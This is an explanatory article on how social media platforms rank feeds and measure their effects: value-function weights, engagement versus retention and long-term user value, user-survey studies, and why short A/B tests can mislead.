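# Why social media platforms struggle to measure what their recommender systems do to users, and how ranking can move from short-term engagement to long-term value

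## How a social media feed is ranked and measured

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. On social media the items are mostly posts and videos, and the ordered list is the feed that appears when someone opens the app. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter) all have a feed. A large platform runs several recommender systems because it ranks suggested accounts, notifications and advertisements separately.

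Early social media feeds relied less on software to select posts. In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, and neither site yet had a button for resharing other people's posts. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in an explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how resharing then let posts spread from person to person, and how platforms have since moved towards feeds in which software picks posts from anywhere on the site by predicting each user's reaction. TikTok's main feed works almost entirely this way. Order matters even in a feed of followed accounts because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

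A platform records almost everything a user does with a feed, down to the seconds spent on a video. These records show what people react to, but not whether they are glad, months later, that they spent the time.

### Ranking one feed, step by step

When a user opens the app, the system has to narrow a pool of up to billions of items to a few dozen. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by academics and industry veterans, divides this work into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks out candidates with a quick calculation, because the pool is too large for a thorough one. In the ranking stage, it scores each candidate for this user at this moment. Finally, in re-ranking, it changes the order to serve other goals, such as variety.

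X has published its code, which makes an unusual amount of this process visible. X says that one model scores posts from followed accounts and strangers together. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the August 2026 version, reports that a single request to load the feed gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps the 50 with the best scores and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a further check on what X may show removes some posts after the ranking.

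Facebook ranks posts in a similar way. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says the system first collects recent posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. More than 100 models then predict how likely the user is to comment on each post, share it, watch its video or hide it. The system combines these predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts the posts by it, while avoiding several posts in a row from the same group or page. It adds advertisements and recommended posts from strangers last.

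The predictions come from signals, meaning any data about the user, the post or the situation. Facebook uses thousands of them, from the time of day to the number of times someone has clicked on photos. The models learn from whether users responded to posts the system showed them in the past. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the most useful signals tend to be how often the user has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one.

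### The value function

A list of probabilities does not yet put posts in order. Someone has to decide how much a likely comment is worth against a likely click, and the value function (some sources say "value model") holds that decision. It is the formula that gives each item its ranking score for a user, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w1·p(click) + w2·p(comment) + w3·p(watch) + other terms

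Here p(click) is the predicted probability that this user clicks on this post, and w1 is the weight the platform puts on clicks. The terms for comments and for watching a video to the end are defined the same way.

The table below shows hypothetical model predictions for one user and three invented posts, each with a short video: a celebrity teaser, a political quarrel and a bicycle repair lesson. The last two columns give the scores under two different sets of weights, leaving out the other terms for now.

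| Post | p(click) | p(comment) | p(watch) | Score with w1 = 2, w2 = 10, w3 = 1 | Score with w1 = 1, w2 = 2, w3 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity teaser | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Political quarrel | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| Repair lesson | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

The first set of weights puts the quarrel first and the repair lesson last, while the second puts the repair lesson first and the teaser last. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. Only how much the platform values each reaction has changed. Facebook made a choice of this kind in 2018, when it changed its weights to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions".

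The "other terms" can matter as much as the first three, and many are negative. Suppose the models also predict a 0.5% chance that this user will report the political quarrel to the platform, and the weight on reports is −200. That subtracts 1 point from the quarrel's score. Under the first set of weights, the score drops from 1.50 to 0.50, and the quarrel falls from first place to last.

A weight of that size is realistic. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, dates the release of X's working weights to 13 August 2026. JOPR lists the released weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. It doesn't count likes or reports, so the many readers who divided 234 by 0.5 were wrong to conclude that one report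 cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order at all.

Published weights also go out of date quickly. According to one user's reading of the public code (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight on a viewer marking a post "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December 2026, when the weight on a like was 0.708.

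Other terms have nothing to do with reactions. Some are quality signals, which are scores that do not depend on who views the item, such as the likelihood that it is spam. Others predict how a user would answer a survey question about the post. Facebook has long asked people whether a post was "worth your time", and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer model that ranks short videos using survey answers alongside likes and watch time. Weights can also depend on context. On X in August, the weight on a reply rose from 5 to 20 for original posts whose author and viewer followed each other. Some platforms also fold the sum into a neural network. Staff assign a value to each kind of action, such as a comment, and then train the network on past behaviour, so the training data still reflects their judgement of what each action is worth.

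X adjusts a post's score after summing it. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep at least 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow are also reduced to 75%, so a third post from such an account keeps about a third of its original score. One routine moves a little-seen post from a small account up to around fifteenth place, and another holds back posts that closely resemble each other. X also applies 26 more policy checks to posts from accounts the viewer does not follow than to posts from followed accounts, so a post can reach the author's followers and nobody else.

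### Engagement, retention and long-term user value

Most of the terms in these formulas predict engagement, which is a user's action on a single item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Retention is whether a user keeps coming back over time. Companies track it with daily active users (the number of people who open the app on a given day), monthly active users or the number of sessions.

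Long-term user value is what users would endorse about their use of a platform if they reflected on it, as distinct from what they react to or return for. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ties the idea to people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. It suggests that a platform is failing its users when meaningful numbers of them regret their time there or report a loss of self-control.

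Engagement, retention and the value a user gets from a feed can diverge. A man who opens an app thirty times a day, argues under every second post and goes to bed wishing he had not would score high on engagement and retention. His neighbour, who looks at a local gardening group on Sundays and never taps anything, would score low on most of the platform's metrics, even though she would be sorry to lose the group.

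Engagement, retention and long-term value also differ in how a company can measure them. A platform can record engagement with every post it shows. Retention takes weeks or months to observe, and logs don't tie it to particular posts. As Cunningham points out, a platform can only infer from experiments how much one kind of content contributes to retention. The most direct evidence of long-term value comes from surveys and from settings that users have deliberately changed, but only a fraction of users answer surveys or change their settings.

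### A/B tests and holdouts

The standard way to learn what a change does is to run an A/B test, an experiment that gives a random group of users the changed product and compares them with the rest. Suppose a platform wants to raise the weight on comments. It picks a million users at random, ranks their feeds with the new weight and leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be alike on average in age, habits and everything else. If the first group then writes 2% more comments, and the gap is larger than chance would normally produce, the new weight is the likely cause.

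A holdout is a random group of users who don't receive a change, often for months or years after everyone else has, so that the platform can measure the change's lasting effect. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and still maintained that group years later. A team can also measure the combined effect of many changes by withholding everything it launches from the same small group.

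### Four things a platform can maximise

Critics often say that platforms maximise engagement, and companies often reply that they care about the long term. Both can be right, because "maximise" can apply at several levels of a company. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) separates four of these levels. The paper came out of an eight-hour workshop where 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform, refined 20 draft propositions about ranking. Staff of LinkedIn and Pinterest co-wrote the paper, which gives it an inside view that outside research lacks, but the only evidence for some of its findings is what participants recounted.

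| Level | What it guides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get the new features | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Launch objective | Whether to release one change, after a test of 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views and quality |
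| Value function objective | The order of posts in one feed | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A hypothetical case shows how the metric that decides launches can diverge from a company's goal without anyone intending it. The executives want more daily active users. An engineer proposes giving comments a higher weight in the ranking, and a two-week test finds 2% more comments and no detectable change in daily active users. The team launches the change because comments rose. It makes thirty such decisions in half a year, nearly all of them based on comments, though nobody decided to prioritize comments over retention. The team then compares its other users with a holdout group that didn't receive the changes. Whether or not daily use has risen, this comparison measures only the combined effect of all thirty changes.

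Companies rely on engagement partly for practical reasons. In an explainer for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan argues that a goal such as keeping users happy can't guide software that must choose the next post for one person, since no good method connects that choice to its distant result. Engagement provides a signal for every post. According to Cunningham, executives would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily active users, and would even accept fewer users now if someone could show with confidence that more would come later. He says teams still get short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

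Moehring and colleagues put more emphasis on money. Businesses that sell advertising benefit from clicks and views this quarter, companies reward product teams for short-term gains, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences. Both explanations can be true, and both lead to the same daily decisions. Companies may also be changing what they announce. In 2023 Cunningham wrote that most publicly traded platforms reported active users each quarter, but that he knew of none that published total engagement. In *2026* (2026), a post about its performance, Meta credited ranking improvements on Facebook with a 7% lift in views of posts and videos in the last quarter of 2025, and reported double-digit growth in the time Americans spent on video. These are growth rates rather than totals, but they resemble the metrics companies use to decide launches.

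Meta says it wants Facebook's ranking to serve people over the long run, not only while they are looking at a post. None of the typical measures in the workshop paper's four levels records whether users think it does.

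## Why engagement predicts return visits but misjudges value

Platforms have a good reason to rank by engagement even when their goal is loyal users, because people whose feeds aren't ranked that way use the product less.

In 2018 Facebook gave some users a nearly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent 3% less time on the site after 10 days, and that their time was still falling when the experiment ended. Cunningham adds that their engagement fell by about 20%. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a leaked internal report on what appears to be the same test, which covered 0.05% of users. Users in the test hid 50% more posts, which suggests that the feed had become worse at picking posts they liked. Facebook still earned more from them while the ranking was off, so a company that cared only about that month's advertising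 income would have had a reason to leave it off.

Twitter's evidence covers a much longer period. The users it kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, according to a 2022 analysis by Bandy and Lazovich that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A gap that large is unlikely to be a temporary reaction to an unfamiliar feed years into the experiment.

The public evidence on return visits is weaker. Cunningham puts the typical long-term gain from engagement ranking at 1% to 9% more daily active users, but the published results of the 2018 test and Meta's larger chronological-feed tests in 2020 don't include that measure. At the workshop that led to Cunningham and colleagues' paper, staff from several platforms said their own long-running experiments showed substantially lower retention on chronological feeds. Their accounts agree, but outsiders can't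 check them.

The experiments also compare feeds that differ in more than their use of predicted engagement. The normal feed's ranking formula included many other terms, such as quality scores, while the chronological feeds usually kept some filters and variety rules. The results show that a modern ranking formula keeps people coming back better than recency does, but not that engagement predictions account for the whole difference.

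Predictions of engagement probably deserve some weight in ranking. A woman who opens every post about tomatoes is probably interested in tomatoes, and a feed that uses this information will serve her better than one that doesn't. Her comments also please the people who wrote the posts, which gives them a reason to return too. Workshop participants thought that actions requiring some effort or intention were the most useful guide to retention. They considered a long comment more useful than a short one, and a bookmark or a follow more useful than a passing view.

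### Faults that show only later

Engagement can misjudge value because users often engage with content before they can tell how good it is. They click on a headline before reading the article, and share a claim before finding out whether it is true. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with attractive but tasteless apples. The problem is small for jokes and pictures, which people can judge immediately, but large for factual claims.

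He sketches a model of how publishers respond. Honest publishers pick their most intriguing headline from the true ones, while dishonest publishers pick from every headline they can invent. Readers who click on a true headline gain more the more intriguing it is, but they gain nothing from clicking on a false one. Readers can't tell the two apart, so they learn to distrust intriguing headlines in general.

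Suppose honest and dishonest publishers put out equal numbers of headlines, and let κ be the level of intrigue above which false headlines start to appear. In the long run, a headline whose level of intrigue s is above κ is true with probability κ/s, so half the headlines are false at twice the threshold and three quarters are false at four times the threshold. Headlines below the threshold are all true but attract fewer clicks. Although readers in this model are as sceptical as they should be, the most-clicked headlines still include all the false ones.

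YouTube ran into this problem with video titles and thumbnails. Its explainer on recommendations describes someone looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one promising video after another, only to find fans in their bedrooms talking about the match. A system that counts clicks would treat each of those disappointing videos as a success. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared the company's old method to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

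Business Insider reports that on 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time, rather than views, the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views immediately dropped by 20%. YouTube later extended the change to search. It summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch also raised long-run retention, but the public evidence for this is limited. The explainer they cite, by YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, gives the fall in views but no figure for retention. According to Business Insider, YouTube found that just as many people were visiting the site as before, while watch time was rising significantly. The early gain was therefore in how much people watched, though retention may have improved later.

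The motives can also be read in more than one way. In a 2012 post for video makers, YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, and noted in the same passage that it would bring its partners more revenue. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, find both accounts in the literature. One is that watch time exposed misleading thumbnails and the other is that long sessions sold more advertisements than clicks did, and both can be true of the same decision.

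Watch time is a better measure than clicks because it is lower when a video disappoints viewers within seconds, but it doesn't reflect disappointment they feel only the next morning. Goodrow admits that "not all watchtime is equal" and describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube later surveyed viewers about what they had watched.

### Weighing engagement against quality

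Viewers don't always notice what is wrong with an item. A false health claim, for example, can hold someone's attention to the end and leave them pleased to have heard it. Platforms therefore also score items for quality, and these scores are often lower for items that get more engagement. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

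Such findings are hard to interpret because the way a platform selects posts can make engagement and quality look opposed even when they are unrelated. If a platform shows only posts whose combined engagement and quality pass a threshold, any visible post that is low on one must be high on the other. Cunningham points out that the 2019 document doesn't make clear whether it covered all available posts or only those people saw. Based on their own data, many workshop participants still thought the conflict was real and large, especially for political and health content.

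Cunningham's model shows what such a conflict implies for ranking. In the model, r is an item's effect on a user's retention, e is its predicted engagement and q is its predicted quality. All three are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so a post with e = 1 has predicted engagement one standard deviation above average.

A platform can estimate r for a single post from e and q if it knows three correlations:

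- ρe, between engagement and retention
- ρq, between quality and retention
- γ, between engagement and quality

If the three quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted sum, a·e + b·q. The weights a and b have to reproduce the correlations:

ρe = a + γb

ρq = γa + b

The first equation says that engagement is associated with retention partly in its own right (a) and partly through the quality that tends to come with it (γb). The second does the same for quality. Solving the pair gives Cunningham's formula, in which E[r|e,q] means the expected value of r given e and q:

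E[r|e,q] = [(ρe − γρq)e + (ρq − γρe)q] / (1 − γ²)

With the invented values ρe = 0.3, ρq = 0.1 and γ = −0.4, the weight on engagement is about 0.40 and the weight on quality is about 0.26. Ranking by engagement alone puts a sensational post (e = 1.5, q = −1) above a solid one (e = 1, q = 0.5). The formula reverses that order because the expected effect on retention is 0.35 for the sensational post and 0.54 for the solid one.

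The result depends heavily on γ, the correlation between engagement and quality, as the table shows. Only γ changes in the table, while ρe and ρq stay the same.

| γ | Weight on engagement | Weight on quality | Sensational post | Solid post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

When good posts tend to be engaging (γ = 0.4), a quality score adds almost no information beyond engagement. If they tend to be dull (γ = −0.4), quality deserves far more weight than its correlation of 0.1 with retention suggests. That correlation understates the benefit of quality because good posts also tend to lack engagement, so the full benefit shows up only when comparing equally engaging posts.

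A platform can learn the signs of these quantities from experiments. If retention is higher with engagement ranking than with no ranking, ρe must be positive. Cunningham infers that a and b are both positive if adding a small weight on quality raises retention further. He believes the real pattern resembles the first row of the table, where engagement and quality both help retention but work against each other.

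The formula corrects engagement's errors about retention. It has no term for whether users are glad they came back.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

That gap would remain even if a platform had no interest in profit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a company that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

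In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability p, it wants another, and the user continues to the next item without making a decision. The reflective self chooses whether to stay or leave only when the impulsive self doesn't want another item.

The reflective self gains an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability k. With every item, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

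A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − k) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Then the reflective self is finished, but the user stays until the impulsive self lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items bring no value and still cost W each. Adding up both parts gives:

items per session = 1/(1 − k) + p/(1 − p)

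net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − k) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this. If the net value would be negative, it doesn't open the app in the first place.

The next table shows some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call content with a high p "moreish", because it makes people want just one more.

| Feed | p | k | Items per session | Net value per session |
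|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tested either of the middle two feeds against the starting point would see the same increase in session length, from five items to nine. One of these feeds nearly doubles what the user gets out of a visit and the other cuts it by four fifths, but the company can't tell from session length which one it has tested.

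The last row shows what happens if the platform keeps making the feed more moreish. Sessions lengthen to an average of ten items, at which point the net value has fallen to zero. With a further increase, the heavy user deletes the account, although the dashboard would have shown steady growth until then.

Platforms don't necessarily need to remove everything moreish, because people often enjoy the content that hooks them. Suppose that raising p from 0 also raises the value of each item, with v = 2 + 0.8p and k still at 0.80. Net value then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 when p reaches 0.5 and the average session is six items long. Sessions are longest, at nearly fourteen items, when p is about 0.9, but by then net value has fallen to zero. Engagement and net value rise together until p reaches 0.5, after which longer sessions bring less net value. A platform that measures only engagement can't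 detect that turning point.

Some other usage data does help. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app on a given day, the feed is probably becoming more moreish at the expense of value, since users with better alternatives are leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest watching what people do when the app proposes a break. Users who are still interested will carry on, but those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so it is a bad sign if many do. Similarly, if autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish.

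These clues all depend on an assumption about how a break or an autoplay button affects the two selves, and a company can't confirm that assumption from behaviour alone. Asking users is more direct. A company could ask them how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with how much they do spend. For example, the user in the third row of the table wants five items but sees nine. The company could also ask users how satisfied they were after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

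The model is theoretical and treats every item as an independent draw from the same pool, so it leaves out harm that builds up across a series of posts. Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell, describes such harm in an interview, *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025). While she was struggling with an eating disorder, Instagram kept showing her exercise and healthy recipes. Each post was harmless on its own, and a moderator would have had no grounds to remove it, but together they fed an obsession. Because she kept watching, ranking by engagement favored showing her more. This is one person's experience and her explanation is still a hypothesis, but it describes harm that scoring posts individually would miss.

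### What users say about the posts that engagement picks

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested on Twitter whether the two selves really want different posts (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

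The comparison feed drew on the same followed accounts, so a difference between the two feeds reflects what the ranking added. This answers the common objection that engagement-ranked feeds may be full of anger because people chose to follow angry accounts.

The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed much more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents afterwards (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

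Participants said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more overall, rating them 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it did well on time spent but barely succeeded, or failed, at showing people tweets they wanted. Readers also reported feeling angrier, sadder and more anxious with the engagement-ranked tweets, but a little happier too, so the emotional effects seem to have been mixed.

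Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each person. They scored the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility between political sides, and more happiness.

The improvement also made the feed more one-sided. Partisanship fell mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility fell because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets, they cut hostility without making the feed more one-sided, which suggests that the problem is fixable. However, the feeds were simulated from only twenty tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.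 The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. Nobody used the alternative feed for a week, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result by asking people about their values instead of individual posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to detect the same values in posts, then compared each user's ordering of the values with the feed's, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

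The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts correlated slightly negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain it. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to did so much less, and for Democrats the association was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. X's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, so a user who argues with posts she dislikes may be shown more of them. The explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the analysis of individual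 behaviour relied on 961 actions by 149 people.

If this is right, part of the problem is how platforms weight different actions, rather than their use of engagement itself. Likes and reposts matched people's values reasonably well in this study. A platform could get closer to what users care about by changing which actions it weights most, even before running a survey.

### Returning is not the same as benefiting

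A defender of current practice could accept all of this and still argue that pursuing retention solves the problem. On this view, people who regret their visits will stop coming, so a company that wants long-term daily users has to give them something worthwhile.

The model of two selves partly supports this. Its users come back only if they expect to gain, so a return visit carries information that a long session doesn't. But it doesn't show how much they gain. A user whose visits have a net value of 1 and a user whose visits have a net value of 9 both return, and each counts as one daily active user. Most of the value a company provides to its users can therefore disappear before retention falls.

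Even that holds only if users foresee their own behaviour correctly. Someone who opens the app every evening for five minutes, and is surprised each time to find that an hour has passed, will keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this kind of self-control problem in a 2022 experiment on digital addiction, and found that people used social media less when they could limit their own future screen time. People who set such limits expect to want more screen time than is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the economists' work, along with an earlier study by Tromholt, as evidence that people did not appear less happy when experimenters induced them to stay off social media, and that some appeared happier.

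People can also have sound reasons to return to a platform they wish did not exist, so self-control can't be the whole explanation. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2025) study this situation, which *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) describes as a "participation trap". People join because everyone else has joined and they don't want to be left out. They may be worse off than if the platform had never existed, and they could escape only by leaving together.

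A student deciding whether to use an app that all her classmates use might face the following choices (the numbers are invented):

| Situation | Her well-being |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | 0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −1 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −3 |

She joins because −1 is better than −3, and she opens the app every day without any lapse of willpower. If a researcher took it away from her alone, she would be 2 points worse off, and the researcher might conclude that the app was worth 2 points to her. But if the app vanished for everyone, she and all her classmates would each gain a point. Retention, time spent and even an honest answer to "would you miss this app?" would all make the app look valuable.

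*Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* describes a related trap in what people post. In its model, users who care about being popular express a more popular opinion than the one they hold. Each user gains from doing this, but their real opinions disappear from the platform, and they end up reading more posts they disagree with. On intensely debated topics, they can be worse off than if everyone had been sincere. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to think that what people post, like what they click, may not show what they would like to see.

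### The case for trusting what users do

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their words, for reasons that apply well to social media. Survey answers may not predict what people will do, and people may say what they think the questioner hopes to hear. A man who tells a survey that he wants more long articles about foreign policy, then scrolls past every one, has given conflicting evidence about what he wants, and the survey answer isn't obviously the true one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the reflective self's wishes are the person's actual preferences.

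User surveys often strengthen the case for ranking by engagement. Platforms tend to worry about what Cunningham calls sensitive content, which includes nudity, bad language, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Such posts often attract engagement, and showing fewer of them often lowers retention. Cunningham writes that platforms have surveyed users about these posts and have often been disappointed to learn that people feel fairly positive about them. In his experience, answers to most survey questions correlate strongly with engagement but weakly with quality. For example, people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time.

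YouTube's account is more reassuring. Goodrow says that most viewers don't want recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules, and that surveys find only a very small share of viewers satisfied by them. The two accounts may differ because YouTube's covers material like a video claiming that orange juice cures cancer, while the other covers material like rude jokes and angry political posts. YouTube also had an interest in showing that its viewers agree with its policies. But even Goodrow acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with a video that says the Earth is flat, and he says YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it.

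At that point a platform is overruling the user, for the user's own good or someone else's, rather than correcting a faulty measurement of what the user wants. This can be justified, since false medical advice can injure people who trust it, and abuse harms its target even when the audience enjoys it. But engineers at Facebook who called such decisions paternalistic had a point, and it applies to critics of engagement too. Milli and colleagues found that people say they want fewer posts from their political opponents, so anyone who wants feeds to follow what people say they want has to accept feeds with fewer of those posts.

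Companies have tended to avoid debating the issue. According to Cunningham, platforms often try several wordings of a survey question and keep one whose answers agree with their own measures of quality and sensitivity, so users are asked odd questions such as whether a post is "good for the world". He reports that in 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid the words "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to speak only of what users prefer.

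## What short experiments miss about slow and small effects

Companies decide most ranking changes from short A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities compared their practices. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and a social media platform can sometimes finish one in less than a week. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run more than 100,000. The outcomes these companies care about most take a quarter or a year to show up. They can't wait that long for every test, so they assume the early result will roughly hold.

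That assumption is usually right about direction. Netflix researchers re-examined 200 of the company's tests and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Microsoft looked for a test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Workshop participants thought the published literature overstates how common reversals are because a reversal makes a more interesting story.

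These findings are less reassuring for social media feeds. Two months is a short time, and Netflix sells subscriptions to films and series. Teams also tend to stop a test early if it has a very large effect, good or bad, so long tests are not a representative sample. Most importantly, reversals cluster in a few kinds of change, including changes to how a platform scores the quality of content. A company that wanted to rank by long-term value would have to make such changes often.

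### Early results that reversed

Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality rules. The most important missing rules were those against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked internal document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't give the size of the eventual decline. A team that had to decide after a month would have concluded that the quality rules reduced activity on Facebook.

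When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that still had the old ranking, so a two-week test would have shown only the drop. The figures come from YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, quoted in John Doerr's 2018 book *Measure What Matters*.

In another Facebook experiment, which ran for more than a year, the company sent some users only the notifications it considered relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more time there than users who still received every notification. Meta's analytics team published this result in 2022, and Sigerson and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, cite it as an example of a reversal.

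Meta has reported similar tests on Instagram, though without a reversal. Meta (2022) describes choosing notifications by how much extra activity each would cause rather than how likely the user was to click. Instagram then sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that a more varied mix also reduced the number of notifications and raised engagement rates. The 2025 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because dropping notifications that people ignore raises the average response to the rest.

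When Pinterest removed the part of its system that keeps the feed varied, users saved more posts on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer and their sessions had become shorter. He, He and colleagues report this in a 2026 post on the company's engineering blog. They also describe a feedback loop in which people who see a narrow range of posts can engage only with that range, and the models learn from this engagement to narrow the feed further. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain was still growing after four months.

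Companies chose to publish most of these results, and some favored a feature the authors had built, so the results can't show how often reversals happen. They do show that a platform can reject a good change, or keep a bad one, by deciding too early.

### Why effects change with time

After a product changes, engagement may fall as the appeal of something new wears off, or rise as people get used to the change. The Microsoft paper *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the first pattern "novelty" and the second "primacy". Both are forms of user learning, in which people change their behaviour because of what they have experienced.

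An early effect can also vanish because the change affects only a person's first visit. *Novelty and Primacy* describes a Microsoft test in which an application showed a special page the first time someone opened it after an update. Views of the regular page were expected to fall because the special page replaced it on that visit. With about 300,000 users in each group, the researchers could detect the effect changing during the first week, and by the end of the third week no significant effect remained. At Pinterest, a test of badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new, raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to a still worthwhile 2.5%.

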